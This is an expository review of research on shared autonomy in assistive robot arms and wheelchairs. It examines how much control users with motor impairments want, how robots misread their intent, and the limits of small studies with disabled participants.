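In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let users choose how much the robot helped. Seventeen people, four of them with spinal cord injuries in the neck, used a joystick to steer a MICO arm towards objects to grasp and bowls to scoop from. Three settings determined the robot's share of control: how confident it had to be before it helped, the confidence level at which its help stopped increasing, and the largest share it could take. Participants said "more", "less", "little more" or "little less", and an operator adjusted the settings to match.

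A single request for "more" help could greatly increase the robot's share of control. In an invented example, the robot starts helping when its confidence in the user's intent reaches 0.3, and its share of control rises linearly to a maximum of 60% at a confidence of 0.7. At a confidence of 0.5, it has 30% of the control. If "more" lowers both confidence thresholds by 0.1 and raises the maximum share to 70%, the robot's share at the same confidence rises to 52.5%.

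In a study by Gopinath, Jain and Argall, participants first tried a robotic arm with no help and with minimum, medium and maximum help. They then adjusted the setting until they were satisfied, which took ten minutes on average, and did so again before the second task. In 7 of the 34 rounds, people were slower with the setting they chose than with maximum help, by at least one standard error. In 14 rounds, they switched modes more often. The researchers conclude that people were not simply minimising time or effort.

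Those counts are weak evidence for the conclusion because each average came from only three trials. If the two settings had been equally fast, chance would have produced a gap of that size in about six of the 34 rounds. The change between the two tasks is better evidence. On the second task, uninjured participants asked for less help (p = 0.006) but performed worse, while the four injured participants asked for more help (p = 0.020) and performed better.

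The injured participants may have made this choice because they were happy to hand over control or because they found the joystick too hard to use without more help. Like an idle joystick, a request for help can reflect both ability and preference. But these participants could ask aloud with little effort, so difficulty in asking probably did not distort their choices.

A physical control can introduce that distortion. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) gave 24 people from a university's participant pool a dial that set the robot's share of control anywhere from 0 to 100%. Participants used a joystick to steer a Kinova arm to a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee, and could turn the dial at any time. The dial started at 50%, and the average setting stayed at or near 50% in 54% of the 192 trials. It was around 100% in 20%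 of trials and at zero in 5%. In two-thirds of trials, participants didn't touch the dial after they started moving the arm.

Collier and colleagues suspect that the dial's starting position influenced people and that the dial was too much to think about while steering. A user with one working hand would have to let go of the joystick to reach the dial. If that user never turned it, software that learned from the dial's position would record the designer's default as the user's preference.

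### The feeling of being in control

Collier and colleagues measured how robot assistance affects the sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions cause what happens. Each of 24 participants fetched a small can with the robot's share of control preset to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, without being told the figure. They then rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." Ratings fell as the robot's share rose. Participants noticed differences in the robot's share of about 20 percentage points or more.

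Participants who felt more in control tended to move the arm along longer paths (r = 0.52). This doesn't show that an efficient path itself feels worse, because more help from the robot both shortens the path and lowers the rating of control. In some trials where the robot had a high share of control, people took a nearly ideal path and still gave ratings above neutral.

One theory of agency holds that people compare what they expected an action to do with what it did, and feel less in control when the two differ. Collier and colleagues therefore propose measuring the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual motion, which a robot could calculate as it moves. If the user pushes straight ahead and the robot's own command is 60° to the left at the same speed, the angle is 14° when the robot has a 25% share of control, 30° at 50% and 46° at 75%. If the two commands point the same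 way, the angle is zero whatever the robot's share, so a robot could in principle contribute much of the motion without making the user feel overruled.

The measure assumes, though, that users push the joystick in the direction they want the arm to move. Suppose a user wants the book on the right but can only push left. In this study the arm moved only while the user was pushing the stick, so this user would have to push left for the robot to carry the arm right. The angle between the push and the arm's movement would be 180°, even though the arm was moving where the user wanted. A robot that cut its help whenever the angle grew would withdraw it from this user just when its guess was correct. Collier and colleagues warn that their findings do not transfer directly to disabled people, who may experience agency differently.

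### What disabled users said

The study that researchers cite most often on this question is *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, a 2010 conference paper by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues. In Florida, they randomly assigned ten people with spinal cord injuries in the neck to two groups. One group steered every movement of a six-jointed robot arm by hand. The other clicked on an object in a camera picture, and the arm fetched it. Both groups picked up six everyday objects from a high and a low shelf in weekly sessions for three weeks. At the end, participants rated the device's effect on their lives from −3 to +3.

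| Rating | Manual group | Autonomous group |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.18 | 1.97 |
| Adaptability | 2.70 | 2.13 |
| Self-esteem | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| Average | 2.19 | 2.00 |

The autonomous group worked faster and with fewer commands but was slightly less satisfied, by an average of 0.19 points. That gap is less than a third of the standard deviation within the autonomous group, which scored higher on self-esteem. Each person tried only one mode, so no one chose between them. The journal article, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), concludes more cautiously that autonomy reduced effort but did not bring a matching rise in satisfaction. It also reports that by the end both groups took about the same time, because the manual users had improved so much with practice.

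Satisfaction also seemed to depend on whether the user or the robot was at fault for poor results. In the autonomous group, people who had to click more were much less satisfied (r = −0.90), while in the manual group the link was weak (r = −0.30). Kim and colleagues infer that people tolerate their own mistakes better than the robot's. That is plausible, but the manual group's satisfaction ratings were close together, which would make any link hard to detect.

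Errors matter more in feeding, because the robot brings a fork to the user's face. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) invited ten people with mobility impairments to eat fruit from a robot arm. In the low-autonomy version, the user chose how the fork should spear the fruit, and when and how it should approach the mouth. Each partly autonomous version made one of these decisions for the user. The researchers also demonstrated the errors that automation could introduce. Participants showed no clear preference for more autonomy. Eight more people judged videos of the system online, and some results suggested that people may prefer the least autonomy when certain errors are frequent, but no difference was statistically significant.

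Collier and colleagues cite Bhattacharjee and colleagues' feeding study as showing that participants tended to prefer versions that took more effort but left them in charge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make a weaker claim, and a sample of ten is too small to distinguish indifference from a modest preference either way. "Low autonomy" also means different things in the two experiments with disabled users. In the feeding study, the robot made every movement itself and asked the user only for decisions, whereas Kim and colleagues' manual group had to steer the arm. Someone might gladly give up steering but still want to decide when the fork approaches.

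Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024) tested such a division in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* at a trade fair for rehabilitation and care. Their software calculates the most useful directions of movement at each moment and offers them to the user, who picks one and steers along it. After brief training, all 24 wheelchair users who tried it, 23 of whom had limited or no arm and hand function, could fetch objects from a shelf.

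The best level of autonomy may also change within a single meal. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025), five people with motor impairments and a community researcher used a feeding robot in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room, and a community researcher ate ten meals with it at home over five days. One lesson was that things will go wrong, and that users can recover if they can vary the robot's autonomy.

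### When volunteers preferred full automation

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite preference. In the experiment, 30 adults without disabilities worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, each controlling a robot that served food or drinks. Participants chose between two options by imagining a movement to the left or right, which electrodes on the scalp detected. They made other choices with an eye tracker and cancelled a selection by clenching their jaw.

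| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user did | Drove the robot, chose objects and actions | Chose places, objects and actions | Chose a meal and a drink |
| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average time in seconds | 483 | 425 | 151 |

Participants generally preferred full automation and rated it easiest to use and least demanding. They tended to feel more in control with shared autonomy, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). Setionago (2026), in *Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users*, a press report on the experiment, emphasized shared autonomy's higher success rate, but that difference was only two pairs out of fifteen and was not significant either.

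The lead may also have come mostly from the input method rather than the level of autonomy. In the fully automatic version, people chose their meal through a brain signal, which the software decoded correctly only 59% of the time in offline tests, where guessing would give 50%. In the shared version, they picked objects with an eye tracker. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that the gap might have been different if the fully automatic version had also used the eye tracker.

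*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* (2020) cites earlier work in which users of brain-controlled devices preferred more control even though high autonomy performed better. The disagreement may come from differences in what people stood to lose. Most people would hand over a chore like serving simulated pasta in an experiment, but someone who depends on others for every meal may value doing part of it themselves. Douglas and colleagues asked their participants whether people with motor disabilities would want the same level of control, but they could only guess.

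### Fighting a robot that has guessed wrong

Keeping control matters most when the robot has the wrong goal. Suppose the user pushes right for the glass while the robot heads left for the cup at full speed. In a blending system, the arm moves right only if the user's share of the control multiplied by the strength of their push exceeds the robot's share. A weak push loses much sooner:

| Strength of the user's push | Largest robot share the user can overcome |
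|---|---|
| Full | 50% |
| Three-quarters | 43% |
| Half | 33% |
| A quarter | 20% |

A user with a weak wrist may be unable to override a blending weight that an able-bodied tester overrides easily. Pushing against the robot is also evidence that the software's guess was wrong, so the software's confidence in that guess should fall. But this only helps a user who can push back and keep pushing until the guess changes.

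The user must also notice the mistake. If the cup and the glass lie in nearly the same direction, the arm's movement looks right until late in the reach, and then the user has to undo the movement. Even when the robot guesses correctly, a user who doesn't know this keeps steering when they could have let go.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, have the robot reveal its guess through the way it moves. At each step, it picks the movement a with the highest score:

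score(a) = λ × [log P(a | inferred goal) − log P(a | closest rival)] − remaining distance to the inferred goal

P is the Boltzmann model of the user, applied to the robot's own movement. The bracketed term is zero when a movement suits both objects equally, and positive when a person would be more likely to make that movement if they wanted the inferred object than if they wanted the other one. λ sets how much weight clarity gets relative to efficiency. With λ at zero, the robot takes the shortest path, and with a higher λ it swings wide of the other object so that its target is obvious.

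Twenty people first tried legible motion, which is meant to show the robot's inferred target, in an on-screen test. The two targets were about two degrees apart as seen from the start. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked which target the robot had inferred. People were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, close to chance, compared with 96% with legible motion at the medium setting and 99% at the high setting. They rated how well they had worked with the robot no higher at the high setting than at the medium one, and some found the strongest version too assertive.

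Fifteen people steered a six-jointed arm to one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible motion cut their control effort by 27% (p = 0.004) and raised the average intuitiveness rating from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10, but trials took about 1.2 seconds (12%) longer.

These results mostly concern the benefit of knowing that the robot is right. Liu and colleagues did not test confident wrong guesses, and they acknowledge that clear, forceful help towards the wrong object could be harder to resist. Their software gives the user 60% of the control when it is unsure and as little as 20% when it is confident and close to the goal. Even with 60%, a user who can push the stick only halfway would contribute 0.3 against the robot's 0.4 if the two were steering in opposite directions. As with VOSA, letting go of the stick hands control to the robot, even if the user is too tired to object.

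Seeing the mistake earlier helps such a user little without an easy way to stop it. One example is the jaw clench in Douglas and colleagues' system, which needs no arm strength and which the software recognised 96% of the time.

### How the error could sustain itself

A wrong guess may also affect the evidence the robot collects afterwards. If the robot overrides commands it rates as unlikely, its records will contain fewer of them, and the user may give up on commands that never work. The robot may then treat their absence as proof that the user doesn't want them.

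The software's corrections can distort its record of a user's habits. Take the sip-and-puff user from the earlier example, whose hard puffs register as soft 30% of the time and whose soft puffs register correctly 90% of the time. At a certain point on the route, the software assumes a 90% chance that the user wants to switch modes, which is high enough that it replaces every soft reading with a switch command. Hard readings already mean switch, so the robot switches modes every time. If the software then re-estimates the user's habits from the commands the robot carried out, it will conclude that the user always wants to switch there, and it would conclude the same if the user had wanted to keep moving every time.

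If the software had saved the original readings, it could have found its mistake. Suppose the user wants to keep moving 20% of the time. Then 42% of the readings will be soft, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and software that knows the error rates can work back from 42% to the true 20%. The 2020 software by Gopinath and colleagues did not learn from its own corrections, because the experiment prescribed the route. The loop can arise only if a designer adds such learning, and it is an open question whether any assistive robot in daily use has it.

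Most evidence that people stop trying comes from medicine. After a stroke, many patients use their weaker arm less than they could, which clinicians call learned non-use. The usual explanation is that early attempts with that arm fail while the other arm succeeds, so the patient learns to avoid the weak one. The psychologist Edward Taub developed the idea from experiments on monkeys that had lost feeling in one forelimb. In the therapy that grew out of his work, patients wear a mitt on the good hand and practise with the weak one. In a large American trial published in 2006, this therapy improved arm function more than usual care did. Some of the disuse was therefore reversible, so judging those patients' ability by how much they used the arm would have underestimated it.

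This applies to a joystick or a straw only by analogy. The people Herlant and colleagues interviewed often gave up on eating with their JACO arms, which shows that users abandon tasks that take too much effort, but no software was overruling them. Kim and colleagues found that manual users needed fewer commands and less time as the weeks passed, while the autonomous group mainly became more consistent. That fits the idea that people improve at what the robot leaves them to do, but it doesn't show that anyone lost a skill or stopped attempting a command.

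The last step repeats the joystick error, which makes the robot even less likely to offer the book. Each step is plausible, but the complete loop is a conjecture. Testing it would take months of records of what users attempted and how the robot responded each time.

A designer could guard against the loop without waiting for that study. The robot could save every raw reading and occasionally pass an unlikely command through unchanged where a mistake would do no harm, such as in open space with an empty gripper. It could also sometimes prompt the user to try a command they have stopped using. A push to the right that has failed for months may work again after a new joystick mounting or a change of medication, but the robot can't detect this unless the user tries it.

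## Do the results hold for people with motor impairments?

Nobody knows yet for most of these methods. Able-bodied volunteers did much of the testing, which cannot show how the software treats someone who is unable to push right. A few researchers have tested their robots with disabled users. Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Independence in the Home*, spent seven days with a man who steered a wheeled robot by moving his head. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tested their assistance with volunteers in an office and then with one man with quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) in his home.

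### Who took part

| Study | People tested | With a motor impairment | Interface | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farhadi and colleagues, BRACE | 12 | 0 | Game controller | On screen |
| Gopinath and colleagues, sip-and-puff correction | 10 | Not stated | Sip-and-puff | On screen |
| Javdani and colleagues, spearing food | 23 | 0 | Two-axis joystick | Laboratory |
| Jonnavittula and Losey | 10 | Not stated | Two-axis joystick | Laboratory |
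| Gopinath and colleagues, user-set assistance | 17 | 4 | Joystick | Laboratory |
| Nejati Javaremi and Argall | 20 | 8 | Three-axis joystick, head array, sip-and-puff | Laboratory |
| Nejati Javaremi and colleagues, collision-based correction | 2 | 2 | Sip-and-puff | Laboratory |
| *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* | 10 | 10 | None (they gave preferences about the robot's behaviour) | Simulated kitchen |
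| Zhou and colleagues, volunteers | 14 | 0 | Game controller | Office |
| Zhou and colleagues, case study | 1 | 1 | Large joysticks and buttons | Home |
| Padmanabha and colleagues | 1 | 1 | Head-worn motion sensor and mouse button | Home, 7 days |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 | 1 | Muscle sensors on both forearms | Home, 12 days |

In these studies, 17 people with a stated motor impairment operated a robot, and each home study had one participant. Two of the three home participants may be the same man. Yang and colleagues describe a 39-year-old, 19 years after a complete spinal cord injury at the C5 level of the neck. Zhou and colleagues, who share several team members with them, describe a 40-year-old, 20 years after the same injury. Some groups of disabled users are larger, such as the 24 wheelchair users Goldau and colleagues met at a trade fair, but those users had only brief training.

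Researchers often start with unimpaired people for safety. *High-density Electromyography for Effective Gesture-based Control of Physically Assistive Mobile Manipulators*, by Yang, Shibata and colleagues (2023), tested an earlier muscle-sensing sleeve on 13 people in a laboratory, and members of the same team later took the technology into a disabled user's home. *CoNav Chair* (2025) tested a shared-control wheelchair on 21 unimpaired adults before recruiting wheelchair users. Everyone drove manually first and used shared control last, so practice could explain part of any advantage for shared control. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), people with severe motor disabilities gave their views on the design, but only people without impairments operated the physical robot.

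### Injured and uninjured operators

Nejati Javaremi and Argall compared eight people with spinal cord injuries and twelve without, who steered the same MICO arm with the same three devices. An occupational therapist helped choose six tasks, including scooping cereal, stacking a cup and unscrewing a jar lid. Each person attempted two of the tasks twice with each device, in an order that varied between people. After the second attempt, they rated how easy the task and the robot had been, and whether they had managed to issue the commands they intended. The three ratings together gave a difficulty score.

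The researchers looked for signs of difficulty that a robot could calculate while someone steers, so that it could offer help without asking. They counted commands and mode switches, recorded heart rate, and measured the smoothness of both the user's input and the gripper's path. The smoothness score is the negative of the length of the curve that plots a movement's speed by frequency. Jerky movements add bumps that lengthen the curve, so they score lower.

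The table shows the correlation of each measure with the difficulty score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Injured | Uninjured |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of commands | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Mode switches | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Smoothness of input | −0.37 | −0.48 |
| Smoothness of the gripper's path | −0.47 | −0.65 |
| Completion time | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Heart-rate variability | −0.14 | 0.10 |

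Every correlation except those for heart rate was statistically significant, and the signs were the same in both groups, but the relationships were weaker among injured people. Suppose a designer fits a model to the uninjured group and applies it to an injured person who switches modes two standard deviations more than average. The model predicts that this person finds the task about one standard deviation harder than average. A model fitted to the injured group would predict half that, so a robot using the uninjured group's model would tend to step in too soon.

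Uninjured participants' difficulty ratings varied greatly by device. Injured participants reported only one moderate difference, finding sip-and-puff harder than the head array. The two groups' ratings of the joystick also differed significantly. Injury had surprisingly little effect on how people gave commands, apart from how often they did so with the joystick, but it did affect the smoothness of the gripper's path.

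Nejati Javaremi and Argall think that if software relies only on the user's commands, designers may generally pool data from injured and uninjured people to get a bigger training set. If it also uses perceived difficulty or the robot's path, they conclude that designers need data from injured people.

The first half of that advice is weaker than the second. A comparison of eight injured participants with twelve others is too small to show that the two groups behave alike, because it could have missed real differences. The differences the study did find could also come from age or sex, since the injured group was 18 years older on average and included one woman, compared with six in the other group. One injured participant's damage was in the upper back, at T2–T3, which usually spares the arms and hands.

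The joystick averages also leave out the person who had no control of their upper limbs, and the head-array averages leave out the person in a neck brace. Each average therefore covers only people who could use the device. Software that assumed ordinary ability would work worst for the two people left out.

### What simulated limits leave out

Restricting able-bodied volunteers' controls is an easier way to study the problem. Jonnavittula and Losey gave students a restricted joystick and added noise, which reproduced the central difficulty because each student wanted a movement that the controls did not allow. The researchers also knew what the students were trying to do, so they could check the robot's inferences. A method that misreads these students will probably misread disabled users as well. Success with the students is weaker evidence that a method will work for disabled users, because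 impairment has features that the restrictions lack.

Spasticity differs from injected noise mainly in its timing. If each reading has an independent random error, averaging 25 readings shrinks the error to a fifth. But if a spasm holds the stick over for all 25 readings, averaging doesn't reduce the error, and the result looks like a steady, deliberate push. Spasms may also depend on posture or what the person is trying to do, so they can push the stick more in one direction than in others.

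Pain and fatigue change how hard a command is to give, whereas a blocked joystick axis stays equally blocked throughout a session and causes no pain. In the cup-and-book example, a user who wants the book pushes right 67% of the time when the push takes no effort, 42% when the effort penalty is 1 point, and 9% when it is 3 points. A tiring user may pass through all three levels in one session, while for a student with a restricted joystick, each push stays either effortless or impossible.

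Studies that recruit injured people do not always capture tremor, spasms and other involuntary movements. Thompson, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2024), in *An Evolution of Assistive Robot Control to Meet End-User Ability*, screened volunteers for these movements, then measured how three people with neck injuries could move their shoulders and arms. They later tested the robot over 13 sessions with one uninjured man.

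Volunteers also meet their restriction for an hour, whereas a disabled person may have had decades to get good at working around theirs. The man in Zhou and colleagues' case study gave himself the top score for experience with both joysticks and robots. Their volunteers' median scores were 4.5 and 4 out of 7. All of them controlled an arm alongside a pretrained neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The network worked alone whenever the user did nothing. When the user gave a command, the software either handed over control completely, averaged the two commands, or gave the network more weight the more closely it agreed with the user. Workload scores on the real arm, out of 100, were:

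| Control method | 13 volunteers | Man with quadriplegia |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 53.8 | 27.5 |
| User takes over | 36.2 | 36.7 |
| Equal blending | 38.5 | 44.2 |
| Blending by agreement | 41.2 | 40.0 |

He found assisted control about as demanding as the volunteers did, but manual control half as demanding as they did. He ranked manual control first, while none of the volunteers did so on the real arm. Assistance made him 15.5% faster on the real arm, with the same success rate. Zhou and colleagues suspect that his expertise explains the preference. He had also practised manual control for years but had no training with the assistance, and he used a different device from the volunteers, large joysticks that he moved with his shoulders. One case cannot separate these explanations, but a designer who relied on the volunteers' ratings would have given him assistance he did not want.

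### A week with a head-worn interface

Henry Evans, who worked with Padmanabha and colleagues, was 62 and unable to speak. A brainstem stroke had left him with quadriplegia, but he could move his head and bend his left thumb enough to click a mouse. His interface, HAT, is a head-worn motion sensor. The angle of the head sets the speed of the robot's base, arm or wrist, and clicks change the mode.

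An earlier version had worked well in two-hour laboratory sessions with 16 non-disabled people and two with motor impairments. Participants controlled the robot by nodding and tilting their heads sideways, and changed modes by speaking. Evans could not speak, and although he could nod through 59° and turn his head 53° in each direction, he could tilt it sideways by only 17°. On the settings the researchers chose for him, the robot began to move at 10° and reached full speed at 35°. If speed rises evenly in between, his furthest sideways tilt would have produced only 28% of full speed, and software that interprets a weak command as weak intent would have constantly misjudged him. The researchers replaced tilting with turning, and speech with clicks.

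Every day Evans used the robot to move a blanket below his knees, wipe his face with a tissue and throw the tissue away. This took about sixteen and a half minutes on the first day and under nine on the last, a fall of 47%. Some of the gain came from two revisions the researchers made to the interface's clicking patterns in response to his comments. His rating of mental demand fell from 6 out of 7 on the first two days to 2 on the last. A single two-hour session would have missed both improvements.

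The week also exposed problems that a short test could easily miss. The robot moved when Evans had spasms or when he looked around the room without first switching to idle mode. When he sat in his wheelchair, his legs sometimes shook involuntarily, which shook his head too. The sensor's estimate of his head angle then drifted, and he couldn't tell until the robot moved. He had suggested mounting the sensor on a chin strap, partly to keep it in place during spasms.

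Padmanabha and colleagues propose software that recognises unintended head movements by their speed and switches the robot to idle, because Evans's deliberate movements were much slower than his unintended ones. This may work for Evans, but if a user's deliberate movements are jerky, the software would discard real commands, and the user would appear to have stopped giving any.

### Fitting an interface to one body

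A body-machine interface uses sensors on several parts of the body and assigns a body movement to each direction of robot motion, which can make mode switching unnecessary. Thompson and colleagues found that their three injured participants kept on average 74% of the uninjured group's range in a standard set of shoulder and arm movements, so the set seemed like a reasonable default for other people with neck injuries.

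*A Customizable Fitting Protocol for the Body-Machine Interface*, by Neylon, Thompson and colleagues, describes a 68-year-old man with an injury at C2, near the top of the neck. The researchers first gave him the default set of movements, with head movements in place of any he could not perform. Three of eight sessions ended early because the software could not build a usable map from his movements. His range of motion had shrunk after a gap in physical therapy. The researchers then assessed what he could move and chose six movements of his head and left hand. None of the next nine sessions failed. The default set had also required them to remove his wheelchair's armrests or restrain his arms, while the new set needed only a support under his left wrist.

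His reaches improved as well. In the two directions that received new body movements, his paths came about 45% closer to an ideal path in the first session. The direction that kept its original head movement barely changed, as expected if the fitting made the difference. But the improvement was not statistically significant, and the session with the new movements came 16 days after the last usable session with the old ones, so he may have regained some of his lost movement. The new set also produced more unintended commands. One of its movements was a diagonal head movement, which passes close to the movements assigned to other directions.

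In the last usable session with the default set, the participant could not complete any part of a reach along one axis. The experimenters had asked him to reach that way, so they knew he was unable to rather than choosing not to. If he had used the arm unsupervised, its log would have shown only that he never moved along that axis.

### When a calibration goes stale

These changes happen over hours, days, and months or years, which Gopinath (2017) lists as separate time-scales of adaptation in *Reliable and Adaptive Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*. Pain or fatigue can alter what someone can do within hours, and a sleepless night or a missed course of therapy does so over days. Rehabilitation adds movements over months, while a progressive disease such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which destroys the nerves that control the muscles, removes them. The home studies cover only the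 shorter time-scales, since the longest lasted 12 days and none followed someone with a progressive disease.

A model that was accurate when the researchers fitted it can therefore make the original mistake later. Suppose the software correctly learned in spring that the user in the cup-and-book example could push right, but by autumn the user no longer can. Five idle steps again raise the probability of "nothing" to 97%, with the book at 1%. The record of successful pushes now seems to confirm this inference, so lost ability looks even more like lost interest.

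Software can allow for the possibility that its calibration is out of date. If it assumed a 37.5% chance that the user had lost the right push, the share of lost sessions under the default fitting, the five idle steps would give "nothing" 60% and the book 40%. The 37.5% comes from one man and is only an illustration. A sensible system would raise that chance as time passed since the last test, and ask the user to try the push when the result would change what it offers. Tests take effort, though, and someone who is losing movement may not want a machine that regularly asks them to demonstrate the loss.

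Learning produces the opposite error. A model fitted to Evans's performance on the first day would have underestimated his ability by the seventh. If he then avoided a command he had mastered, the software would treat this as inability and might keep offering help with an action he had decided against.

### What a handful of participants can establish

Padmanabha and colleagues defend single-person studies as an established method in medicine and human–computer interaction research, suited to examining a technology in depth. This defence is stronger for assistive devices than for most products because clinicians already fit these devices one person at a time. A single case can also disprove a general claim, as the case of the man with the C2 injury did for the claim about the default movements.

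This evidence cannot show how often the fitting procedure fails. Neylon and colleagues have since used a more systematic version with eight people over 67 sessions, and it did not fail for any of them. Even if those eight were a random sample, the procedure could fail for as many as 31% of users at the 95% confidence level.

The participants with motor impairments in these studies are unlikely to be a random sample. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* recruited through a disability registry and required a high-school diploma. Evans and the man in Zhou and colleagues' study had both taken part in a lot of robotics research, and even they disagreed. Evans called the help he received "better than anything I have tried for grasping", while the other man preferred to steer by himself. But they received different kinds of help. Evans's robot only aligned the gripper and left him to make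 the approach, whereas the other man's robot carried on alone whenever he paused.

Adapting a study to disabled participants can also make its results harder to compare. *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) tested three wheelchair users separately from its main group. It dropped the time limit, allowed occasional spoken guidance, tested only its own method and replaced the full questionnaires, which the researchers considered tiring, with an interview. These changes were considerate, but they rule out a direct comparison with the main group's scores.

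More trials with the same person would give stronger evidence. Evans did three tasks with and without the alignment help, and was faster with it on all three, though on one by only a second. If the help made no difference, there would still be a one in eight chance of him being faster with it all three times. With six pairs of trials and the same outcome in each, that chance would be one in 64.
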